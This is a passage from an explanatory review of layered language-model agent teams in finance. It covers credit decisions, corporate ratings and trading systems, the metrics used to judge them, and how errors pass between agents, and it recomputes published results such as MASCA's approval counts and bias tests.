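# Layered teams of language-model agents for financial decisions: how the work is divided, how errors pass between layers, and whether layering improves reliability

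## Background: agents, layers and the measures used to judge them

A layered team of language-model agents is a software system that divides one job among several calls to a large language model, with later calls using the output of earlier ones. A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers have built such teams to score loan applicants, trade shares, extract figures from company accounts and review credit files. Dividing the job makes each part simpler, and a later agent may catch an earlier one's mistake. Banks divide work for the same reasons, with one employee gathering the documents and another approving the loan. But an agent that sees only an earlier agent's summary may also build on a mistake in it, and each extra agent raises the cost because providers charge by the token.

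### What an agent is

Most of this literature uses "agent" broadly, to mean a language model called with its own context, and sometimes with tools, to do one part of a job. The context is all the text the model works from, including instructions, documents and earlier messages. A tool is an ordinary program such as a calculator or a database search. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the context. When it finishes, the agent returns text, often in named fields so that other software can pass the contents on.

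Some authors define "agent" more narrowly. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which the model chooses its own next step, and calls a system a "workflow" if code fixes the steps in advance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, formally define an agent as having four parts: a model, a set of possible actions, a memory, and a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. After each action the environment returns an observation, and the action and observation are added to the history. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, uses a broader definition that counts a single model call as an agent, and concedes that the resulting team could equally be described as one prompt cut into pieces.

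A lender might use three agents to assess a small loan application. An extractor agent reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements and returns a monthly income of $3,000 and monthly debt payments of $900. A risk agent receives those figures, calculates that debt payments take up 30% of income, and writes a short assessment. A decision agent reads the assessment and the lender's policy, then returns "approve" or "decline" with a reason. It cannot check the $3,000 income figure unless the designer also gives it the payslips.

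Now suppose the extractor reports $3,600, having added a housing allowance that appears nowhere in the file. This is a hallucination, a statement by a model that its input or the facts do not support. The debt share falls to 25%, and the assessment that follows is calculated correctly but from a false income. Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues (2025) report a starker case in *Finance Agent Benchmark*, in which LLaMA 4 Maverick made up documents and then tried to extract information from them. Many mistakes are not hallucinations. A risk agent that reads every figure correctly but underrates a run of missed payments has made an error of judgement, and that error also passes to the decision agent.

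### Five arrangements

Kim and colleagues compare five ways of organising agents, which differ in who sends messages to whom.

| Arrangement | Who sends messages to whom | Size in Kim and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody; one model keeps the whole job in one history | 1 agent, up to 10 steps |
| Independent agents | Each agent to an aggregator, never to each other | 3 agents |
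| Agents under an orchestrator ("centralized") | Orchestrator to each worker and back; workers never to each other | 3 workers and 1 orchestrator, up to 5 rounds |
| Peer debate ("decentralized") | Every agent to every other | 3 agents, 3 rounds |
| Hybrid | Orchestrator to each worker and back, plus some messages between workers | An orchestrated team with limited peer exchanges |

A single agent may use tools, and may criticise and redraft its own work, without becoming a team. In Kim and colleagues' design for independent agents, the aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so if two agents report different incomes for the same applicant, the design has no way to settle which is right. Anthropic's guide distinguishes "sectioning", where parallel agents do different parts of a job, from "voting", where they all do the same job and the software counts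 their answers. Liu's team uses sectioning, with three agents each checking a different pair of requirements.

An orchestrator is an agent that assigns sub-tasks to other agents and combines their results. In the loan example, it might ask one worker for income and another for debts, notice that their reports differ on a car payment, and ask again. In a debate, peer agents would read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds, with no agent in charge.

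The extractor, risk agent and decision agent fit none of the five. They form a chain, and the literature often files chains under "hierarchical".

### Authority and sequence

"Layered" can describe two structures. In a hierarchy of authority, a manager agent assigns work to other agents and can send it back or overrule it. In a sequence of stages, each agent works on the previous agent's report, and no agent directs the others. Anthropic's guide treats these as separate patterns, calling the first "orchestrator-workers" and the second "prompt chaining".

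*A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes a payments system organised as a hierarchy of authority. The top agent receives every request and delegates it to a supervisor for cards or for payments. The supervisor passes it to a routing agent, which starts the task or refuses it, and a summary of the outcome goes back up the hierarchy. The top agent and the supervisors can also reject a request. By contrast, *MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes a credit system that is also called hierarchical, but its layers mostly run in order, from preparing the applicant's data to the final approval.

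Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, built both structures to read company filings. Their sequential pipeline is a fixed chain. In their supervisor-worker design, each worker attaches a confidence score to every figure it extracts. The supervisor reassigns any figure that scores below 0.85, at most twice and sometimes to a different model, but a wrong figure that scores 0.85 or higher passes through unchanged.

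An agent's power to overrule others is also separate from its access to the evidence. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) puts control and information flow on different axes. Each agent in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's pipeline receives everything that earlier agents produced, so the last agent, which manages no others, may have a great deal to check against. An orchestrator may have much less. In the pattern described in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), subagents return only "distilled findings", and critical details often drop out after several handoffs. A manager in that position can reject a wrong income figure but has no payslip to check it against.

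One remedy is to keep important data out of the text that agents write. Chua and colleagues store card details and similar inputs in fixed variables, which later steps look up instead of relying on an agent to repeat them. This keeps a figure from changing between steps but does not correct one that was already wrong when it was stored.

### Four tasks and their right answers

A decision to grant credit is judged by whether the borrower repays. A lender finds this out over months or years, and never finds out about the applicants it turned away. Researchers avoid the wait by using old records. Jajoo and colleagues, for instance, tested on 200 applicants from a well-known German dataset, which describes each applicant by 20 attributes and labels them a "good" or "bad" credit risk.

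**Trading.** Researchers judge a sequence of trades by the money it made and the risk involved, since there is no answer key. The result of a single trade arrives within hours or months, depending on how long the trader holds the position, and it is noisy because a foolish purchase can make money. Most studies run a backtest, which applies the trading method to past market data. Backtests are quick, but a language model may have read about the period in training and so know some of what happened next.

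**Extracting figures from company filings.** Companies listed in the United States file annual reports (form 10-K) and quarterly reports (10-Q) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filing states the correct figure, so a researcher can score an extraction by comparing it with the value a person recorded from the same filing. Finding the figure is laborious because the filings are long. The annual reports in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's collection average 142 pages and about 187,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 their pipeline processes at once.

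Studies differ in what they count as correct. Kulkarni and Kulkarni accept a number within 2% of the true one, so an answer can be $100 million off for a company with $5 billion in revenue. They also report a stricter score, the share of documents with all 25 fields correct, which can be much lower. If a system got each field right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every field right in only 28% of documents. For questions that need more than a lookup, Bigeard and colleagues had finance professionals write 537 questions with reference answers. A language model then checks each response for the expert's main points and for contradictions.

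Liu's task is to check credit memos, the documents in which a lender's staff make the case for a loan, against six written requirements. One requirement, for example, is that every income figure in the affordability calculation match the income stated under employment. A program wrote the 300 memos and planted the defects, so the right answers were known before any review began. In a working bank, a defect that every reviewer misses may stay hidden until the loan goes bad. Liu kept a label only when the generating program, a second program that recomputed the label from the finished text, and a large language model that saw neither label all agreed.

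A test's answer key can be wrong even when the test's designers planted the defects themselves. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an older test of auditing agents in which changing one field to plant a defect also broke a second rule. An auditor that reported the second violation was correct, but the scoring counted it as a false positive.

### Measures

Accuracy is the share of all cases judged correctly. It is misleading when one kind of case is much more common than the other. For example, if 70 of 100 loan applicants will repay and 30 will default, a lender that approves everyone without reading any applications has an accuracy of 70%.

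Four other measures separate the kinds of error:

- Precision is the share of the system's positive verdicts that are correct. If "approve" is the positive verdict, it is the share of approved applicants who repay.
- Recall is the share of true positives that the system finds, here the share of good applicants it approves.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good cases and the share of bad cases judged correctly. A system that always gives the same verdict scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

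One lender approves all 100 applicants, while a selective lender approves 49 of the 70 good applicants and declines 21 of the 30 bad ones.

| | Approves everyone | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Precision | 70% | 84% |
| Recall | 100% | 70% |
| F1 | 82% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 70% |

The two lenders have the same accuracy, and the one that never assessed applicants has the higher F1 score. Only precision and balanced accuracy are higher for the selective lender. A credit paper that reports only accuracy and F1 therefore does not show whether its system can distinguish good borrowers from bad.

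In document review, a positive verdict usually means flagging an item as wrong. Recall is the share of real defects caught, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items flagged as wrong. Balanced accuracy is (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2. Recall means little by itself, because a reviewer that flags every item catches every defect.

Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the proportion of items that are defective. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of defects and flags 5% of correct items. In Liu's memos, where 37% of the checks contain a defect, about 91% of its flags would be right. If only 2% of checks contained one, the same reviewer's precision would fall to 27%, and staff would spend most of their time on false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5% in both cases. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure for comparing language-model judges partly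 for this reason.

This measure treats the two errors as equally serious, though lenders seldom would. If a default costs five times as much as turning away a good customer, the selective lender's 9 bad loans and 21 lost customers cost 66 units, only slightly less than the 70 units it would cost to decline all 100 applicants.

Trading studies use other measures, such as the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 0.05% a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the usual number of trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 0.8.

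Short backtests give imprecise estimates of the Sharpe ratio. When daily returns are independent, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is about 1 after one year and 2 after three months. Over a single year, a strategy with no skill would show a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 or more about one time in five. Many studies also report the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from a peak to a later low. A portfolio that climbs from 100 to 120 and then sinks to 90 has a drawdown of 25%, even if it ends the year in profit.

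## Dividing a credit decision among layers

Jajoo and colleagues' credit system, MASCA, splits a loan decision among nine agents in four layers. The design copies how a lender organises its staff, with separate teams to check the data, analyse the risk and give final approval.

| Layer | Agent | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Data analyst | The application | Every field in a standard format, with its code and meaning |
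| | Contextualizer | The application data | A written portrait of the applicant and a score from 0 to 1 |
| | Feature engineer | The prepared data | Financial ratios and a report on them |
| Assessment | Risk modeler | The first layer's combined output | A risk score and the patterns behind it |
| | Income and stability analyst | The same | An income stability score |
| | Debt analyst | The same | A loan feasibility score |
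| | Reward modeler | The same | A reward score and a view of the loan's profitability |
| Optimisation | Risk-reward optimizer | The four assessments | A risk-reward ratio and a recommendation |
| Decision | Decision orchestrator | The optimizer's output and the four assessments | The verdict |

### From application to verdict

MASCA's test uses the German credit records. *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, describes the 20 fields in each record. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts a version that presents each record as a short text. In one record, for which the correct answer is "bad", a 58-year-old applicant wants 6,143 Deutschmarks over 48 months for a used car. The applicant's checking account is overdrawn, but they have held the same job for more than seven years.

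The data analyst only tidies such a record. Its prompt forbids assumptions about missing values but also asks for a dataset with "imputed values for missing entries", which is a contradiction because imputed values are guesses. The contextualizer then writes a description of the applicant and returns a "context confidence score". The prompt defines a score of 1 as the most favourable background. A later agent that sees the score's name but not its definition could easily take a high score to mean that the description is reliable.

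The feature engineer can run code, which protects it from arithmetic errors. But most of its ratios need figures that the German records do not contain. Its prompt defines the debt-to-income ratio as total debt payments divided by disposable income, and credit utilisation as the credit amount divided by the available limit. The records' 20 fields do not include figures for income, total debt payments or the credit limit. Savings appear only in bands, such as "smaller than 100 DM".

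The field closest to a debt ratio is "installment rate in percentage of disposable income", which holds values such as 2 or 4. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the same records, lists this field as ordinal, so each number stands for a band rather than a percentage. If an agent reads 4 as 4%, it passes a false debt burden to the next layer, where all four agents work from it.

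Three of those four look for risk. The risk modeler searches the credit history for warning signs, the income analyst judges whether earnings are steady, and the debt analyst weighs the new loan against existing obligations. The reward modeler makes the case for lending, citing a good repayment record, collateral or the interest the lender would earn, although the records don't include an interest rate either. Jajoo and colleagues compare the two sides to contrastive learning, which trains a model on pairs of similar and dissimilar examples. The comparison is loose, because MASCA trains no model and creates the contrast entirely through instructions.

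The risk-reward optimizer has to combine four scores, but the prompts that produce them set no common scale. A high risk score counts against the applicant, while a high stability score counts in their favour. The optimizer's prompt suggests weighted scoring "if necessary" but supplies no weights. The optimizer is also supposed to compare the result with thresholds in the input, but the German applications contain none. The same four assessments could therefore produce different ratios on different runs.

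The decision orchestrator reads the assessments from the two layers before it and gives the verdict. Despite its name, it assigns no work to other agents. Jajoo and colleagues do not list the original application among its inputs. If an invented debt ratio has shaped all four assessments, they will agree with one another, and the orchestrator, like the decision agent without the payslips, will have no independent figure to check them against.

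### Combining ratings in CreditXAI

*CreditXAI* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides a different credit task, which is to give a company one of eight ratings from AAA to C. A rating counts as correct when it matches the one from a major agency. The system has seven agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Five shape the rating, one writes the report, and one monitors the messages between agents.

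The business-risk agent works from the text of the company's annual report. Software measures how closely this year's text resembles the text from each earlier year, and the agent gives most weight to the ratings from the years that read most alike. If sim_k is the similarity to the report from k years ago, that year's weight is

w_k = exp(α · sim_k) ÷ Σ exp(α · sim_l),

where the sum runs over all the earlier years and α controls how strongly the closest match dominates. The weights only guide the agent, which chooses the rating itself. The financial-risk agent compares each figure in the accounts with the median for the company's sector. It then decides whether to move the company up or down from its historical rating.

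A composite agent merges the two opinions with a formula. Each rating corresponds to a risk score between 0 and 1, and

composite score = w × business score + (1 − w) × financial score.

The weight w on the business score rises when the two scores differ by more than a set threshold. With a weight of 0.7, for example, a business score of 0.2 and a financial score of 0.6 give a composite of 0.32, where equal weights would give 0.40. The rule therefore gives the business-risk agent more influence when the two agents disagree, even though it is right less often than the financial-risk agent (54.1% of the time against 64.7%).

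The governance agent reads the annual report's disclosures about how the company is run, along with the composite rating, and proposes an adjustment. The chief analyst, the last agent, then receives every score, rating and explanation and decides how much to rely on each one, without a set formula.

The published recall figures for each rating grade are consistent with a test set of 394 cases, so it is possible to calculate how many ratings were correct at each step.

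| Step | Accuracy | Correct ratings out of 394 (our arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial-risk agent alone | 64.7% | 255 |
| Composite of business and financial risk | 71.3% | 281 |
| Chief analyst, with governance added | 72.6% | 286 |

The first merger adds 26 correct ratings and the last step adds five, which is too few to rule out chance. Even if the chief analyst had corrected five ratings and introduced no errors, a result at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

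The larger gain of 26 could come from the division of labour or from extra information, because the composite draws on both the annual report and the accounts, while the financial-risk agent uses only the accounts. Shi and colleagues did not give one agent both, so the division of labour may have contributed little.

Past ratings affect accuracy far more than either merger does. Without past ratings, the financial-risk agent's accuracy drops from 64.7% to 28.4% and the composite's from 71.3% to 31.5%. The business-risk agent's falls from 54.1% to 1.3%, well below random guessing among eight grades. A neural network that Shi and colleagues use for comparison scores 65.6% on accounts and report text together, about twice the composite's score without past ratings.

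*A comparative study of forecasting Corporate Credit Ratings* (2020) points out that if 90% of ratings stay the same from one quarter to the next, a program that repeats the last known rating is 90% accurate. CreditXAI works with yearly data, in which more ratings will have changed, but Shi and colleagues do not report how many. If more than 72.6% of the test ratings matched the year before, copying would beat all seven agents. A better test is how many of the changes a system catches. In the 2020 study, random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees) caught between 72% and 83% of them, depending on the industry.

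*Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (2025) compares one agent with a debating team at identifying favourable and unfavourable signs about a company from non-financial information. The team produced deeper chains of argument but took longer. The study measured working time, the structure of the reasoning and how credit professionals rated the reports. None of these measures shows whether the companies later repaid or whether the deeper arguments led to better lending decisions.

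### MASCA's results as counts of applicants

Jajoo and colleagues tested MASCA on 200 of the German applicants, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. The best version used GPT-4o for the earlier agents and o3-mini for the final decision. It reached 60% accuracy, 83.3% recall and an F1 score of 73.3%. The baselines were a single question to one model, the same question with an instruction to think step by step, and a single agent doing all the sub-tasks. None had an accuracy above 45.5%. Jajoo and colleagues conclude that the layered team outperforms all the baselines.

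The percentages are precise enough to recover the applicant counts. If 132 of the 200 applicants were good risks and 68 were bad, the best team's recall of 83.33% means that it approved 110 good applicants. If those make up 65.48% of its approvals, it approved 168 people, 58 of them bad risks. It therefore rejected the other 10 bad risks, for a total of 120 correct verdicts out of 200, which matches the published accuracy of 60%.

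The other team results also fit 132 and 68, but the five baseline rows do not. As printed, each implies a different number of good applicants, from 59 to 106, even though every method saw the same people. Swapping precision and recall in those rows makes all five fit exactly, so the two columns were almost certainly printed in the wrong order. Correcting them also reverses one of the paper's conclusions. Jajoo and colleagues say that GPT-4o, asked once, approves too readily, but the corrected figures show that it approved only 65 of the 200 applicants.

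The next table gives the results as counts, which we calculated ourselves. The last column applies the German data's cost scale, which assigns 5 to approving a bad applicant and 1 to rejecting a good one.

| Method | Good approved, of 132 | Bad approved, of 68 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 44 | 21 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 193 |
| o3-mini, asked once | 63 | 43 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 284 |
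| GPT-4o, step by step | 49 | 45 | 36.0% | 35.5% | 308 |
| Single agent, GPT-4o | 38 | 21 | 42.5% | 49.0% | 199 |
| Single agent, o3-mini | 57 | 34 | 45.5% | 46.6% | 245 |
| Team, GPT-4o | 73 | 39 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 254 |
| Team, o3-mini | 84 | 45 | 53.5% | 48.7% | 273 |
| Team, both models | 110 | 58 | 60.0% | 49.0% | 312 |
| Approve everyone | 132 | 68 | 66.0% | 50.0% | 340 |
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | 34.0% | 50.0% | 132 |

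The best team is less accurate than a lender that approves everyone, and its balanced accuracy is slightly below chance. It approved 168 applicants, of whom 110 were good risks, while choosing 168 at random would yield about 111 on average. Of the 32 applicants it rejected, 22 (69%) were good risks, compared with 65% of those it approved.

GPT-4o, asked once, has the highest balanced accuracy of any model or team, but its lead means little. The test includes only 68 bad applicants, so the standard error on each balanced accuracy is about three percentage points, and neither GPT-4o nor the best team differs detectably from random guessing.

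A second row in the published table repeats the label of a GPT-4o team and lists 72.2% accuracy. A test on 200 people cannot produce that figure, because each person counts for half a percentage point. The row also lists an F1 score of 80.8%, but its precision and recall give 81.2%. Jajoo and colleagues do not discuss the row in their results and treat 60% as the system's score. If the row's figures are right, they imply a balanced accuracy of about 63% on some other set of cases.

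### More layers, more approvals

Jajoo and colleagues tested what the hierarchy contributes by comparing the full system with two simpler versions. In the first, all the agents worked side by side on one level. The second had two levels, one for preparation and first assessment and one for risk and reward. F1 was 58.5% with one level, 66.9% with two, and 73.3% with the full system. They credit later layers with correcting earlier ones.

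| Version | Approved | Bad applicants rejected | Share of approvals that were good | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 128 | 16 | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Two levels | 146 | 14 | 63.7% | 45.7% |
| Full system | 168 | 10 | 65.5% | 49.0% |

These counts (again our arithmetic) point to a simpler explanation. Each added level approved more people and caught fewer of the bad ones. In a group where two out of three are good risks, approving more people raises accuracy and F1 even if the choice is random. Balanced accuracy also rises, but only towards the 50% that any system reaches once it approves everyone. At no stage does the approved group contain a higher share of good applicants than the 66% in the whole pool. (The two-level figures fit 199 cases, so one verdict seems to be missing.)

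The choice of model also changes the approval count. The complete team approved 112 applicants when every agent ran on GPT-4o and 129 when every agent ran on o3-mini. Using o3-mini for only the final agent in a GPT-4o team raised approvals to 168, more than with either model throughout. The reason is hard to infer from the totals. o3-mini may have interpreted GPT-4o's summaries as more favourable than GPT-4o would have, but checking this would require the individual verdicts.

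Some of these systems do worse than chance by more than sampling error can explain, including GPT-4o thinking step by step, which scored 35.5%. A system that is consistently wrong has found a real pattern but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Errors in the data may be part of the cause. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the usual edition of the German records has "severe errors in the coding information", meaning the words attached to the codes. These errors don't affect a statistical model, which learns from the codes themselves, but a language model reads the descriptions, so sensible reasoning from a wrong description leads it to the wrong answer.

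The cost column also calls for caution. Rejecting everyone has the lowest cost in the table, at 132. Under the table's cost scale, a lender should reject anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of being a bad risk, and a third of this group were bad. But the people who compiled the data in the 1970s deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank really had. With fewer bad applicants, approving everyone would look much better. The problem of sorting good applicants from bad would remain, since balanced accuracy does not depend on the proportion of each.

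### Other models on credit data

Jajoo and colleagues tested MASCA only on the German data, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Feng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Empowering Many, Biasing a Few*, tested a range of single models on the German data and on loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. The first two generations of Meta's Llama model scored 66.0% on the German data and 80.8% on Lending Club, matching the share of good borrowers in each dataset. Feng and colleagues concluded that most such models were giving every applicant the same answer. GPT-4's answers did depend on the applications, but it scored lower, at 54.5% and 76.2%. The Llama figures, 66.00% and 80.82%, also appear repeatedly in a results table in *Learnware of Language Models* (2025).

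Models trained for the task can do better. In *Learnware of Language Models*, small specialised language models reached 69.5% on the German data and 97.5% on Lending Club. The Lending Club score is remarkably high for a forecast of default, and it would be worth checking whether any field records events after the loan began. Feng and colleagues quote 80.4% on the German data for a conventional model, but that figure comes from another study, possibly with different test cases.

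MASCA's comparisons do not include a conventional model of this kind, which is a serious omission because lenders already use such models and they are cheap to run. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, compared a random forest with a language model that saw a few worked examples of credit-card defaults. The language model had the best F1 score of any single model, at 0.50, but was worse than the forest at ranking borrowers by risk. Given a random pair of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who did not, the forest gives the defaulter the higher risk 79% of the time and the language model 72%. Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (2024), in *Forecasting Credit Ratings*, also found that language models did worse than a conventional method on company ratings. They attributed this to the models handling text very well and numbers less well. That is relevant here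 because an application in the German data is mostly numbers and categories.

A language model is more useful when the credit file contains long documents. Liu's credit-memo experiment compares a team with a single reviewer on written files.

### The signalling game

Jajoo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their design, based on signalling games, in which a receiver must judge what a sender privately knows from what the sender chooses to show. The applicant is the sender and knows whether their finances are stable. The lender is the receiver and must approve or reject the application after seeing only signals, such as a credit history or an employment record.

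In a separating equilibrium, stable and unstable applicants send different signals, so the lender can tell them apart, while in a pooling equilibrium they all send the same signal, which therefore carries no information. Jajoo and colleagues say MASCA moves towards a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A separating or pooling outcome is one only if nobody can gain by acting differently and the lender's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

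Jajoo and colleagues describe the game in words, without payoffs, so they do not show that either equilibrium would hold. Suppose, for example, that an unstable applicant gets a payoff of 3 by imitating a stable one and 1 by sending an honest signal. Every unstable applicant would then imitate, and both types would send the same signal. Separation could survive only if something reduced the payoff from imitation by more than 2. A lender might do this by checking payslips with employers and penalising forgeries, but MASCA has no such check.

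How much a strong signal tells the lender depends on how often unstable applicants imitate stable ones. If s is the share of stable applicants and m the chance of imitation, the lender's belief after a strong signal is

P(stable | strong signal) = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × m).

In the German test, 66% of applicants were good risks. If every unstable applicant imitates the strong signal (m = 1, the pooling case), the signal carries no information and the lender's belief that an applicant is a good risk stays at 66%. If only 30% of them imitate it, a strong signal raises that belief to 87% (our arithmetic). On the German data's cost scale, a lender should approve when the chance of a good risk is above five in six, or 83%. The lender therefore rejects everyone in the pooling case, but approves applicants with a strong signal when only 30% of unstable applicants imitate.

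A partial rate such as 30% would belong to a third kind of equilibrium, in which some unstable applicants imitate and others do not. Applicants split this way only when both choices have the same payoff. In the invented example, the payoff is 3 for imitating and 1 for not imitating, so the lender would have to reject enough strong applications to make the two payoffs equal.

The lender's side of the game needs payoffs too. To decide, the lender should compare two averages:

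- for approving, P(stable) × the payoff from approving a stable applicant + P(unstable) × the payoff from approving an unstable one;
- for rejecting, P(stable) × the payoff from rejecting a stable applicant + P(unstable) × the payoff from rejecting an unstable one.

Jajoo and colleagues explain how strong or weak signals change the estimated risk of default, but they give none of these four payoffs. Without them, the theory cannot be used to determine how much risk the lender should accept, and it leaves out the cost of losing a good customer.

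It is also unclear how the game applies to the agents. One passage describes the agents high in the hierarchy as the informed senders and those below them as the receivers. In MASCA the information runs the other way, from a first layer that has the application to a last layer that has only other agents' assessments of it. Signalling theory is mainly about senders with a motive to mislead, but the data analyst has nothing to gain from deceiving the risk modeler, so a bad summary is much more likely to be a mistake than a deliberate deception. The experiments cannot settle these questions, because the applicants filled in their forms half a century ago and were not responding to MASCA.

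### Changing an applicant's gender or ethnicity

Jajoo and colleagues tested MASCA for bias by editing applications and running them again. In the gender test, MASCA judged 75 of 115 applications from men correctly (65.2%). When the researchers changed only the applicants' gender, to female, it judged 67 correctly (58.3%). The researchers found seven applicants whom the system approved as men and denied as women, and mention seven more incorrect denials.

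Discrimination would show in the approval rates, and a fall in accuracy alone is not a sign of it. In the third version of the test, which removed gender, accuracy fell to 51.3%, with 59 people judged correctly. If the system were simply marking women down, removing the word should have brought accuracy back towards the figure for men. Perhaps the system is sensitive to any change in that field. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, and a second run on the unedited applications would show how many verdicts flip for that reason alone.

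The field is awkward to edit because it combines sex with marital status. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected edition, sex cannot be recovered from it, since single men share a code with women who are or have been married. A test that edits the words and checks whether the verdict changes is still valid, but some of the 115 "men" may not have been men, and these records cannot be used to compare how the system treats real men and women.

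The German data has no field for ethnicity, so Jajoo and colleagues added one. The published figures are consistent with a test on all 200 applicants. Accuracy was 60% without the field, 57.5% when applicants were described as African or Black, and 52.5% when they were described as Asian. The 60% figure is the system's own score on the unedited applications, although the paper calls it "ground truth".

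Our arithmetic suggests that MASCA is biased against approving Black applicants, whereas Jajoo and colleagues see a bias towards approving them. MASCA approved 153 of the 200 applicants when its input identified them as Black and 168 when its input didn't mention ethnicity. It rejected ten more good applicants and five more bad ones when they were identified as Black.

They also apply the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which a group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. For Asian applicants they divide 52.5% by 60% and get 87.5%, but both numbers are accuracies, and the rule applies to approval rates. For Black applicants the approval rates are 76.5% and 84%, a ratio of 91%. For Asian applicants, an accuracy of 52.5% is consistent with anything from 37 to 173 approvals out of 200, so the 87.5% cannot be used to judge whether the system passes.

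## Dividing a trading decision among analysts, debaters and managers

Trading systems often have agents argue with one another before one of them decides, a stage that MASCA and CreditXAI lack. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a team modelled on a trading firm. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) treats it as the reference design for much of the field. Each day, the team decides whether to buy, sell or hold each stock.

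### One decision in TradingAgents

| Agent | Reads | Passes on | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four analysts (fundamentals, sentiment, news, technical) | Source data, through tools | Findings and a recommendation | Structured report |
| Bull and bear researchers | The analysts' reports and each other's arguments | The case for and against buying | Free dialogue |
| Research manager (the paper's "debate facilitator") | The debate | The side that prevailed | Structured entry |
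| Trader | The analysts' reports and the research verdict | An action, with reasons | Structured report |
| Three risk debaters (risk-seeking, neutral, cautious) | The trader's decision and report | Arguments for changing the plan | Free dialogue |
| Risk manager (the paper's "fund manager") | The risk debate | The final, adjusted decision | Structured entry |

The fundamentals analyst reads a company's accounts and records of its executives' share dealings, while the sentiment analyst scores social media posts. The news analyst reads articles and government announcements. The technical analyst runs code on past prices to calculate indicators such as the relative strength index, which compares the size of recent gains with that of recent losses. The bull and bear researchers then debate for a fixed number of rounds, and the research manager picks the winner. The trader proposes a trade, the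 three risk debaters argue over its size and timing, and the risk manager makes the final decision.

Xiao and colleagues limit free conversation to the two debates because details get lost as messages pile up, as in a game of telephone. The agents put everything else in a shared record they can query, so the trader can read the technical analyst's own report as well as the researchers' account of it. MASCA's final agent cannot look back at the first layer's output in this way.

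The shared record contains reports rather than source data, and only the analysts have tools to fetch that data. The risk debaters are supposed to weigh volatility and liquidity, but the only inputs listed for their debate are the trader's decision and report. If the news analyst wrote that a regulator had dropped a case against Apple when the regulator had only postponed it, the bear researcher could argue that the news matters little, but would have to open the article to discover that the claim is false.

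### Sending lessons back to the analysts

FinCon, another trading system from 2024, has a simpler chain of command, in which analysts report to one manager who makes the decision. It also has a risk component that sends lessons back down the chain. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that FinCon compares more profitable trading episodes with less profitable ones, revises its investment beliefs, and passes them to the analysts. An analyst might learn, for instance, to give less weight to rumours about new products.

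In TradingAgents, most of a day's information moves from the analysts towards the risk manager. FinCon adds a feedback loop through which the outcome of a decision can change how the analysts work, so their bad habits can be corrected. But profit is a noisy measure of an analyst's work. An analyst who read the accounts correctly may be given a false lesson because the share price fell for some other reason, and that lesson then affects every later report. Ren and colleagues note that FinCon keeps no record of how its beliefs changed, which would make such a lesson hard to find.

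*P1GPT* (Lu, Chou and Chen, 2025) uses a different kind of feedback. Its agents are arranged in five layers, which interpret the request, plan the work, analyse the data, integrate the results and decide. If the analysts' reports conflict, the integration layer can request more work or an outside search. Reports that agree on a mistake would not trigger this check.

Agreement among P1GPT's analysts may also be weaker evidence than it seems. On 24 March 2025 the system recommended selling Apple at about $221. On 10 April, with the price steadying around $184, it recommended buying. The technical, fundamental and news agents had all reversed their assessments. In March the fundamental agent stressed Apple's high valuation and debt, and in April its profit margin and cash flow. The lower price did make the shares cheaper relative to earnings, but debt and margins change little in 17 days, so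 the agent may have been selecting facts to match market sentiment.

### How finely to divide the work

TradingAgents gives its analysts roles and broad goals. Miyazaki, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Expert Investment Teams*, asked whether more detailed tasks would work better. They built a team of seven agents on three levels. Technical, quantitative, qualitative and news agents study each company, and a sector agent adjusts their findings to account for the company's industry. A macro agent separately assesses the economy. A portfolio manager uses the sector and macro reports to score each stock from 0 to 100.

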